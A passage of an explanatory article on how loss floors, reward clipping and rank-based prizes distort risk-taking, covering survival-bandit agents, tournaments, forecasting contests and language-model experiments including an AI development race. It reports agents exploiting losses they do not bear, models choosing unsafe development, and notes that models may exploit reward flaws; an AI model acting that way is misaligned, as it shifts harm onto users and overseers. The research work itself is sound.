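With one round left, a larger budget makes the assistant bear more of the extreme answer's possible loss. For a budget b of up to 100, the extreme answer is worth 9.5 − 0.05b to the assistant. The moderate answer is worth 7 once the budget covers its possible loss of 20. The assistant therefore prefers the moderate answer only if its budget exceeds 50. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say the preference switches at a budget of 20, which is too low for the last round.

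The moderate answer can become the better choice when more rounds remain. At a budget of 30 with one round left, the extreme answer is worth 8 and the moderate one 7. With four rounds left and the best possible choices afterwards, the extreme answer is worth 28.2 and the moderate one 28.6. The extreme answer has a 5% risk of ending the conversation and losing the remaining rounds, while the moderate answer cannot end it immediately.

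At budgets of 20 or less, any dissatisfied reaction ends the conversation. The extreme answer then keeps the user 95% of the time and the moderate one only 90%, so an assistant trying to keep the conversation going has no reason to prefer the moderate answer. If it expects enough further rounds, it stops choosing the risky answer and asks for more detail instead, which never drives the user away. In the example, this switch happens somewhere between 100 and 200 expected rounds. The assistant then builds the user's trust by an average of 1 per round instead of 7.

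Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a small budget near the end of play chooses the action with the best average gain, ignoring how bad the losses are. With a small budget and a long future, it chooses the action that makes survival most likely. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. They also show that in the last round a larger budget never raises the agent's expected reward and may lower it. The assistant expects 9 with a budget of 10 but only 7 with a budget of 50, because it has more to lose.

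They then calculated the best strategy for three problems by working backward from the last round: the assistant, a choice among ten randomly generated actions, and a game with two coins. In all three, agents with small budgets and few rounds left expected more reward than they could have earned on average if every loss had counted in full, because they did not bear some of their losses. In the first two problems, agents with longer horizons and small budgets gave up reward to stay safe, and they gave up less as their budgets grew. The calculations assume agents that know all the probabilities and plan perfectly, so they show which strategy the incentive rewards. Whether a trained agent would find the same strategy depends on how it learns.

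### Penalties, bonuses and longer horizons

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that increasing the penalty for the outcome the principal fears most has no effect once the loss exceeds the agent's budget. For example, lowering the reward for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000 changes nothing for an assistant with a budget of 10.

They propose rewarding an alternative that cannot lead to the feared outcome. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would make the assistant ask for more detail in the last round. This rules out the −100 but leaves the user with an average of 1, which is worse than the 4.5 from the extreme answer. A bonus for satisfaction would not steer the assistant to the moderate answer, because the extreme answer satisfies the user more often. Ordinary dissatisfaction is the only reaction unique to the moderate answer, and few designers would want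 to reward it.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also propose making the agent plan further ahead. It needs to look more rounds ahead when its future rewards are worth more, and fewer when the safer action has a larger advantage in survival. When the budget is low, however, planning far ahead leads the assistant to keep asking for detail instead of giving the moderate answer. The researchers argue for both remedies mathematically but did not test either on a trained agent.

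A larger budget would also work, but nobody can simply raise a user's patience to 50. Designers of training environments often have an easier option because they compute the reward themselves. They can end an attempt at bankruptcy and still subtract the whole loss from its score. The assistant would then compare 7 with 4.5 and choose the moderate answer. This requires the designer to measure damage that appears after the attempt ends, such as a debt the human must repay.

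### Floors, caps and symmetric clipping

Clipping a reward replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. How clipping affects risk depends on which end the designer clips. The table compares each of three gambles to a sure reward of 0, using limits of −10 and 10.

| Rule | Even chance of 20 or −20 | 90% chance of 5, 10% chance of −60 | 90% chance of −5, 10% chance of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
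| No clipping | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Floor at −10 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Cap at 10 | −5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Both limits | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

The convex floor makes the fair, even gamble attractive, and the concave cap makes it unattractive. When both limits apply symmetrically, these effects cancel for that gamble, but the agent is still not neutral toward risk in lopsided gambles. It accepts gambles that offer small gains with a rare disaster, which lose 1.5 on average, and refuses gambles that offer small losses with a rare jackpot, which gain 1.5 on average.

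Early deep-learning agents for Atari video games used a severe form of symmetric clipping. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. This let them use the same learning settings for every game, even though scores differ enormously between games. However, the agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. It would value a sure point at 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 50 points at only 0.1, although the gamble is worth five times as much on average. With losses, clipping favors the gamble instead, because the agent would value a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 points at −0.1 and a sure loss of one point at −1.

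### Why learning from experience can produce caution

In the survival bandit, the agent knows the odds. An agent that has to learn them by trying the options may become too cautious even if its reward is linear and unbounded.

Suppose a learner can choose between a sure 5 and a coin flip that pays 12 or 0. The flip averages 6, so it is the better option. The learner tries each option once and from then on chooses whichever has the higher average so far. Half of these learners get a 0 on the first flip and never try it again. Another eighth get a 12 followed by two 0s, which lowers their average to 4, so they also stop flipping. By the third flip, five in eight learners have settled for the worse option.

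Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Learners discover when they have overrated an option because they keep choosing it, but they stop choosing options they underrate and so don't correct the mistake. Options with more variable results produce more early disappointments, so learners tend to abandon them even when their average is higher. Niv and colleagues (2002) found a similar bias in simulated foraging bees, which learned to avoid flowers with variable rewards despite having no built-in dislike of risk.

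*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to learners who do not give up an option entirely, and finds that the bias appears even if they only take fewer samples after a bad impression. Reinforcement learning is similar, in that a model produces low-scoring answers less and less often. The paper also cites evidence for the effect in people, including psychological experiments on risk-taking and a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016) that used field data to explain the risks executives take.

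More exploration weakens the effect. If the learner in the example had to flip the coin at least 100 times before settling, it would almost always see an average above 5. Feedback on options the learner did not choose would help too. Neither remedy removes the distortion that a floor on losses creates in the reward, so a learner with such a floor that explores thoroughly will discover that gambling earns more reward. Caution in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward is well designed, because the agent may have stopped exploring before it discovered this.

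### Language models and stated payoffs

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models a budget of $1 and a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Play stops when the money runs out, and the prompt asks the model to maximise its expected returns. If bankruptcy cancels the unpaid loss, gold is the better first choice in a three-round game, with an average final budget of $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver. Silver is the better first choice when there are ten rounds.

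Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold for the three-round game and silver for the ten-round game. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose silver for both. Two models without extended reasoning also chose silver for both. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as illustrations rather than statistics. The prompt also doesn't specify what happens to the unpaid $9 after a lost first flip. If the player still owes it, silver is the right choice in both games, so the models that chose gold had assumed the player wouldn't owe it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this assumption in its three-round calculation but not in its ten-round one.

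In larger tests from 2026, models were mostly more cautious when they had little left to lose. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit poker at six-player tables. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 while the others kept their full stacks. Most models then entered fewer hands, and several raised less often before the shared cards appeared. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less with 100 chips, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed.

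These results do not contradict the survival bandit. Having few chips limits how much a poker player can win from each opponent as well as how much the player can lose. The prompt also gave the models no goal. It included instructions to give a legal action and consider the odds and stack sizes, but did not mention winnings, survival or how many hands remained.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes of a gamble that was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times an average amount. They looked for the smallest guaranteed sum each model would take instead. As the average rose from $10 to $10 million, four frontier models became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at the lowest stakes and about 8% at the highest.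 Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

In another test, the gambles paid in tokens, and the prompt sometimes gave the tokens a consequence, such as extra computing power for an AI or money for a person. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were toward caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these consequences.

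Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to choose the option with the higher average and pay less attention to the story around it. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but more often chose on other grounds. Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newer models and often turned down the higher average in realistic scenarios. If a model chooses by the stated average, a prompt that states a limit on losses should make it gamble, as the reasoning models did with the gold coin.

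A model that answers one prompt cautiously may not do so on a similar one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads. The average prize is infinite, yet the median bid was only $10 at one of the two randomness settings tested. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which can only make it less valuable, most models bid $21, exactly the average prize. Their low bids in the original game apparently did not come from a stable dislike of risk, since the same models bid the full average prize once they could calculate it.

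Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in an investment task, but the measured preferences were inconsistent across prompts. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in cooperation games by the same number, which should make no difference to a player who maximises the average payoff. The five models' willingness to cooperate changed anyway, often in opposite directions. The games tested cooperation rather than gambling, but the result is a reason not to treat a stated payoff as if it were a reward.

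A payoff described in a prompt is information that the model may use or ignore. The model does not receive the payoff, and the result of the gamble does not change the model. A training reward, however, changes the model so that some answers become more likely, whether or not any prompt mentions the reward. A model could therefore answer every lottery question cautiously even after training that favoured risky behaviour in another task, such as writing code. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model will exploit flaws in its reward or break safety rules when it acts as an agent.

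Training can change how models answer such questions. Buchanan and Foster used further training to give a model a chosen attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training a model toward a written description of a risk-averse character raised its risk-aversion score from 0.53 to as much as 0.96. In both studies, the researchers picked the attitude in advance. To test whether a floor on losses produces risk-taking by itself, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the floor and one without, and compare the risks they take.

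## Prizes for rank and the choice of risk

A prize for rank can make variance attractive even if nothing limits an agent's losses. The score may rise linearly with performance, but the prize depends on how many rivals that score beats. Suppose there is one prize and each rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Against one rival, a score of x wins with probability x/10, which is linear in x. Against nine rivals, it must beat all of them, which happens with probability (x/10)^9, a steeply convex function. A sure 5 then wins about once in 500 contests. A coin flip between 0 and 8 averages only 4 but wins about once in 15. Forecasters who compete for the best score and developers who compete for the top of a leaderboard face payoffs of this kind.

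### Leaders and trailers

An entrant who is ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose one fund manager leads another by 10 points with one quarter left. Both expect the same return for that quarter, and the difference between their returns is normally distributed. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, the trailing manager has a 16% chance of winning. The chance rises to 31% if the standard deviation is 20 points and falls to 2% if it is 5 points.

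The trailing manager can widen the range of possible gaps between the two scores by making risky investments. The leader can narrow that range by investing safely, or by copying the rival's portfolio so that both rise and fall together. The payoff has the same shape as a threshold bonus, with the rival's score as the threshold.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, write that Bronars (1986) was the first to treat risk as a deliberate choice in a tournament, and that he found trailing players take more risk and leading players take less. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, likewise found that entrants with a low average, a large handicap or poor earlier results should choose high variability. They add that an entrant in the middle may do best with an intermediate amount.

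### The winner-take-all equilibrium

When everyone can gamble, each entrant's best gamble depends on what the others choose. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no entrant can do better by changing only their own. In the standard model, n equally able entrants compete for one prize. Each may choose any distribution of scores with mean μ, as long as no score is below zero. Without this floor, an entrant could make a high score nearly certain by accepting a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

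Myerson (1993) found the solution in a model of election campaigns, and Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, give a short derivation. Let F(x) be the probability that an entrant scores x or less. If everyone chooses the same F, a score of x beats the other n − 1 entrants with probability

P(x) = F(x)^(n−1)

No single score can have a positive probability. If one did, entrants would sometimes tie at that score, and any of them could win those ties by aiming slightly higher, which would barely change their average score.

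P must also be a straight line over the range of scores that entrants use. If it bent upward, each entrant would do better to gamble between the two ends of the range, and if it bent downward, each would do better with a sure score of μ. In both cases entrants would abandon F, so F would not be an equilibrium.

The line starts at P(0) = 0 and reaches 1 at the highest score in use, x̄, so P(x) = x/x̄. An entrant whose scores average μ therefore wins with probability μ/x̄. Since the entrants are identical, that probability must be 1/n, which makes x̄ equal to nμ. Setting F(x)^(n−1) equal to x/(nμ) gives

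F(x) = (x/(nμ))^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and nμ

No entrant can do better than this. The chance of winning is proportional to the score up to nμ, so every distribution on that range with mean μ wins with probability 1/n. A score above nμ uses up more of the fixed mean than nμ does, without raising the chance of winning.

The average squared score under F is n²μ²/(2n − 1). Subtracting μ² gives the variance:

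Var(X) = μ²(n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

With two entrants, the variance is μ²/3 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2μ. With ten, the variance is 81μ²/19, or about 4.26μ², nearly thirteen times as large. The best possible score is ten times the mean, but half of all scores are below 2% of the mean.

These gambles leave the average unchanged, but they hurt a principal who dislikes variability, such as an investor with savings in a single fund. A principal who keeps only the best entry benefits, because the best of ten scores averages 100μ/19, about 5.3 times the mean.

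### More prizes and the one-half rule

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, studied contests in which a fixed share of entrants win. Each entrant should take as much risk as possible if fewer than half win, and as little as possible if more than half win. Entrants should also try to make their results differ from everyone else's when there are few winners, and resemble them when there are many.

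The rule follows from symmetry. If scores are symmetric around their mean and only a few entrants win, the score needed to win is above the mean, so a wider spread raises the chance of reaching it. If most entrants win, the score needed is below the mean, so a wider spread raises the chance of falling short. Under this rule, raising the number of prizes in a ten-person contest from one to four would not change anyone's behaviour, but raising it from four to six would end all risk-taking.

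*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of symmetry, and the sudden switch disappears. Suppose nine of ten entrants win a prize and everyone plays safe with a score of 5. Because all ten tie, each has a 90% chance of a prize. One entrant could instead take a gamble with a 99% chance of scoring about 5.05 and a 1% chance of scoring 0. The entrant's average score would still be 5, but the chance of a prize would rise to 99%. A symmetric distribution rules out this gamble because the small chance of a large loss would have to be matched by an equal chance of a large gain.

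Entrants who can freely choose their score distribution always gamble to some extent, but the form of the gamble depends on the share of winners. If one of ten wins, most scores are low and a few are very high, with a standard deviation of 2.06μ. If nine of ten win, most scores are slightly above the mean and a few are very low, with a standard deviation of 0.23μ. The longer tail is on the high side when fewer than half win and on the low side when more than half win.

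Fang and colleagues also found that making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking. Suppose four entrants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the organiser moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one, making the prizes 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. Everyone receives at least the lowest prize, so only the amounts above it affect behaviour. The gap between the third and last prizes has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, so entrants have less reason to avoid coming last. For the same reason, penalising the last-placed entrant reduces risk-taking, but extending the penalty to the next-lowest ranks increases it again.

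### Risk and effort

Entrants usually choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the model in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002), they take excessive risk and make little effort, because extra risk makes the result depend less on effort. If the difference between two players' results has a standard deviation of 10, an extra point of performance raises the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, but only by about 2 if the standard deviation is 20. When both players gamble, both can work less and each still wins half the time.

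Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the entrant with the most moderate output, which can sustain high effort and low risk. Jacober and Santos-Pinto found that overconfidence can have a similar effect. When two players both greatly overestimate their ability, each believes they are the favourite and so prefers low risk. They may then work harder than realistic players would.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that gambling can reduce wasted effort. Unlike Hvide's, their model has a floor at zero, and it lets entrants add any fair gamble to their effort. They compare it with a contest without noise, in which the hardest worker always wins. In that contest, entrants have to vary their effort unpredictably, because a rival who knew how hard they would work could work slightly harder and win. Varying effort is wasteful if each extra hour is harder than the one before. With gambles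 available, entrants can work steadily and let their output vary instead.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and an effort of x costs x². With two entrants, average effort is 0.67 without gambling and 0.50 with it. With ten entrants, it is 0.18 without gambling and 0.22 with it. For this cost function, gambling raises effort and leaves entrants better off when there are six or more of them. Kim and colleagues prove the same for any such rising cost if the contest is large enough. The result doesn't show that gambling would improve a contest that already contains a lot of luck.

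In a later version of the paper, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) asked how to divide the prize money when entrants can gamble freely. For a wide range of cost functions, giving everything to the winner produces at least as much effort as any other division. An organiser who dislikes variable output may still prefer to share the prizes and accept less effort.

### Gambling at a loss

The gambles so far have been fair, but Seel and Strack (2013), in *Gambling in contests*, examined gambles that may lose money on average. Each entrant privately watches a value that moves at random, such as a portfolio, and decides when to stop. An entrant whose value reaches zero is bankrupt and must stop. The highest final value wins the only prize. If the value tends to fall over time, stopping immediately would be best for whoever owns the money, but entrants continue because a modest final value rarely wins.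 Expected losses are largest when the downward trend is moderate.

The equilibrium formula in Nutz and Zhang (2021), *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, can be applied to a contest in which ten entrants start at 100 and their values move randomly with a standard deviation of 1 per period. If values fall by an average of 0.001 per period, the average final value is 76. If they fall by 0.01, it is 47. If they fall by 0.1, it is back up to 70, because entrants then lose so much by waiting that they stop much earlier.

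More equal prizes reduce the damage. If all but the last of the ten entrants receive the same prize and the value falls by 0.01 per period, the average final value is 98 instead of 47. However, no entrant then finishes above 105, while the best entrant under winner-take-all finishes at about 166 on average. Nutz and Zhang prove that a single prize always maximises the expected top result, even when gambling loses money. A single prize therefore suits a firm that wants one outstanding design, but more equal prizes are better for an investor who holds an average fund.

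### Experiments with people

Fang and colleagues tested their theory on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student played one of seven kinds of contest for 20 rounds. Students distributed 100 markers, each representing a 1% probability, over scores from 0 to 50. Putting a marker on a score of k used k units of a budget of 900, so the average score could not exceed 9. A student could avoid risk by putting all the markers on 9. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and awarded prizes by rank.

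Most earlier experiments let participants choose only how much variance to take. This one recorded the whole distribution, so it could also show whether students preferred rare successes or rare failures.

| Contest | Prizes from last place to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, four players | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Convex prizes | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
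| Linear prizes | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Concave prizes | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| All but last win | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Winner takes all, two players | 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Three of six win | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The five four-player contests ranked in the predicted order, although the differences between convex and linear prizes and between concave prizes and all-but-last were not statistically significant. Adding two players and two losing prizes to the two-player contest raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, as predicted. Students in the four-player winner-take-all contest favoured rare high scores, but less strongly than the theory predicts. Students in the contest where all but the last won favoured rare low scores, whereas under the one-half rule they would all have chosen a sure 9.

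The prediction that failed was that players would take more risk in a larger contest. The two-player and six-player contests both reward half of the entrants, but the score needed to win is easier to guess in a larger group. Players should then avoid scores near it and choose either very low scores or scores comfortably above it. Fang and colleagues expected this to raise the standard deviation from 5.2 to 6.8, but the observed figure was slightly lower in the larger contest. Students did avoid the middle a little more there. But they also put only 3.5% probability on scores above 18, the highest that the theory allows in either contest, compared with 7% in the two-player contest. That may have hidden the predicted increase.

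Experiments with simpler choices also support the main result. In *Grind or Gamble?*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2020) let participants pay to raise either the average or the spread of their performance. Participants invested more in spread when the winner took everything. A scheme with three levels of prizes gave the organisers some control over both investments, but participants adjusted slowly. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that trailing participants took significantly more risk than front runners, and that they took more risk the further behind they were.

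Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested the Seel–Strack contest in the laboratory by having participants decide when to stop a randomly moving value. Participants deviated from the theory, and Fang and colleagues report that this was partly because they enjoyed playing when something was at stake. Some of the risk-taking in contest experiments may therefore have little to do with the prizes.

### Finance professionals and mutual funds

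In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if rank did not affect their pay. Students who were behind did so only when rank determined pay. Removing prize money may therefore not remove finance professionals' incentive to gamble if they still see a ranking.

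Mutual fund managers have a financial reason to care about rank. Investors move money into highly ranked funds, and Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which this inflow is a convex function of rank. Since funds charge fees on the assets they manage, a rise in rank near the top increases fee income more than the same rise lower down.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the second half more than funds that were ahead. Busse (2001) repeated the comparison with daily returns, which measure volatility more precisely than the monthly returns used before, and the difference disappeared. The best-known field evidence that trailing funds take more risk may therefore partly reflect imprecise measurement.

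But Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that the threat of dismissal restrains risk-taking by managers with poor rankings. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that young managers' probability of losing their jobs rises ever more steeply as their relative performance falls. This gives them a concave payoff, while flows of investors' money give their fund a convex one. The theory of Fang and colleagues implies that such managers will choose portfolios that usually do slightly better than average but occasionally do very badly.

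If convex rewards cause risk-taking, funds should take less risk when their rewards become less convex. Fang and colleagues cite Kim (2019), who found that convexity and risk-taking both declined between 2000 and 2008. This fits the theory, but other changes in the industry over those years could also have reduced risk.

### Races between people and between language models

In two studies from 2026, people and language models played a simplified race between two AI developers. In each round, a player chooses Safe development, which advances one step, or Unsafe development, which advances one and a half steps and has a higher immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, each further round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which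 the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, if the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

The loser faces no setback, so a player who expects to lose gives up nothing by choosing Unsafe, much as the owner of a failing firm gives up nothing by gambling with lenders' money. But Unsafe is also faster and has a higher payoff per round, so players may choose it even if they don't want variance.

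Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people. The results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums, and their risk attitudes, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first choice, the estimate was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Leaders who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe showed no such reduction. The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor than the lead, with players more likely to choose Unsafe after their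 opponent had done so. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, and Eriksen and Kvaloy's result is stronger evidence for it.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

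GPT-5.4-nano almost matched people's average rate of Unsafe choices, but its choices were hard to predict from anything that had happened in the race, whereas people's choices depended mainly on the opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in how much its choices depended on the opponent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues also sorted the games into eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

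In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. This matches the idea that trailing players take more risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed: leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time and last-place players 50%. Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who choose them often tend to become leaders. The experiment did not assign positions at random, so it cannot separate this explanation from an effect of position on the next choice. When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

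The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking version raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of the models' choices may also reflect errors about who was ahead. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run the same test on the seven models in the main comparison.

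## Why best-score-wins forecasting contests distort reports

Most forecasting contests add up each entrant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe this as the standard design in *WOMAC* and name Kaggle and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, among its users. The score usually comes from a proper scoring rule, which gives an entrant the best expected score when she reports her true beliefs. But an entrant who wants the prize cares about her probability of beating everyone else, not her expected score.

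MacKay points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that a prize for first place is not a linear function of the score, so honest reports are no longer guaranteed to maximize an entrant's expected winnings. Because an entrant has to beat the best rival, her most profitable report depends on what her rivals are likely to report.

### One question and two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event does not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance is 80%.

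The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.1825, a difference of (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225. Reporting 0.91 would raise her expected score by only 0.0121 and win in the same cases, but it would leave less room for error if she has misjudged what her rival will report.

She can gain from exaggerating even if she has no idea what the rival will say. Let p be her belief, r her report and F(r) the chance that the rival reports a lower number. She wins if the event happens and the rival is lower, or if it does not happen and the rival is higher. Ignoring ties, and assuming that the rival's report carries no information about the event, her chance of winning is

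p·F(r) + (1 − p)·(1 − F(r)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·F(r)

If p is above one half, a forecaster's chance of winning rises with F(r), so reporting 1 does at least as well as any other report. Against a rival who is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 wins 68% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 80% by reporting 1.

If both forecasters reason this way, both report 1 and a coin toss decides the prize. Neither gains by reporting less than 1, because a lower report would win only if the event did not happen, which they give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The organiser learns that both consider the event more likely than not, but not how confident either is.

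### When the score matters as well as the rank

Forecasters often care about both accuracy and rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled this in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. Each of two forecasters receives a payment from a proper scoring rule plus an explicit or implicit bonus for outperforming the other. They found that a forecaster who faces an honest rival should typically push the reported probability toward 0 or 1. They also studied the equilibrium in which both forecasters care about rank.

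A simplified version shows how the size of the bonus matters. Suppose a forecaster's payment is a bonus b if she wins, minus her Brier score. Her rival is equally likely to report any number. For a belief p above one half, her best report is

r = p + b·(2p − 1)/2, or 1 if that is lower

If she believes the probability is 0.8, she reports 0.83 when the bonus is 0.1, 0.9 when it is 1/3, and 1 when it is 2/3 or more. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate, because moving her report in either direction makes it less accurate without raising her chance of winning.

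A fairly small bonus can sustain the equilibrium in which both forecasters claim certainty. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, suppose each knows what the other believes. If the first forecaster lowers her report from 1 to her true belief of 0.8, her expected Brier score improves by 0.04, but her chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%. She therefore stays at 1 if the bonus exceeds 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13. The second forecaster stays at 1 for any bonus above 0.025.

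Lichtendahl and Winkler note that this exaggeration makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it. In the simplified version with a bonus of 1/3, for instance, a report of 0.9 implies a belief of 0.8. But every belief of 0.875 or more leads to a report of 1, so the decision maker can't recover the exact belief from that report.

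### Whether more questions restore honesty

Real contests usually ask dozens of questions or more, and many organisers assume that having so many questions makes honesty the best policy. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) call this assumption folklore in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, and quote a remark in Aldous (2021), *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". The quotation is slightly unfair to Aldous, who was writing about the expected score and acknowledges that someone who cares only about winning should misreport. His simulations are good evidence against the assumption.

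Aldous simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each entrant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, upward or downward at random on each question. This error ranged evenly from 0 for the best entrant to 0.3 for the worst. Between two entrants, the more accurate one usually won. For example, an entrant with an error of 0.10 beat one with 0.15 about 78% of the time. Yet the winner of the whole contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won.

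In a simpler case, suppose the true probability is 0.5 on all 100 questions. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and always scores 25. Someone who randomly says 0.4 or 0.6 on each question averages a worse score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. That variation lets them beat the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Against 100 such rivals, the perfect forecaster's chance of winning is below one in a million. If she adds the same kind of random errors to her own forecasts, her chance rises to 1 in 101. Errors of this size worsen her average score only slightly because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

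The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 0.05 or more, the more accurate entrants soon regained the better chance of winning, though less reliably than one might expect. The model also assumes that entrants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so a real crowd of 300 produces fewer combinations of errors than the simulated one. Aldous cites evidence that the Good Judgment Project's top performers stayed accurate two years in a row, which would be surprising if they had mostly been lucky.

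In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated contest entrants who distort their forecasts on purpose. In one contest with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. The honest forecasters also did worse than unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky.

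In another simulation, a perfect forecaster faced 30 rivals over five questions about continuous quantities. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five raised this to 17.3%. The benefit of distorting a single forecast became much smaller once a contest had more than about ten questions, but longer contests may still reward distortion because an entrant can distort many forecasts.

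### Why a clear favourite hedges

A forecaster who is far better than her rivals has the opposite incentive. Like a fund manager who is ahead, she wants to make her result less variable. Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive can lead her to report less confidence than she has, and that adding questions does not remove it.

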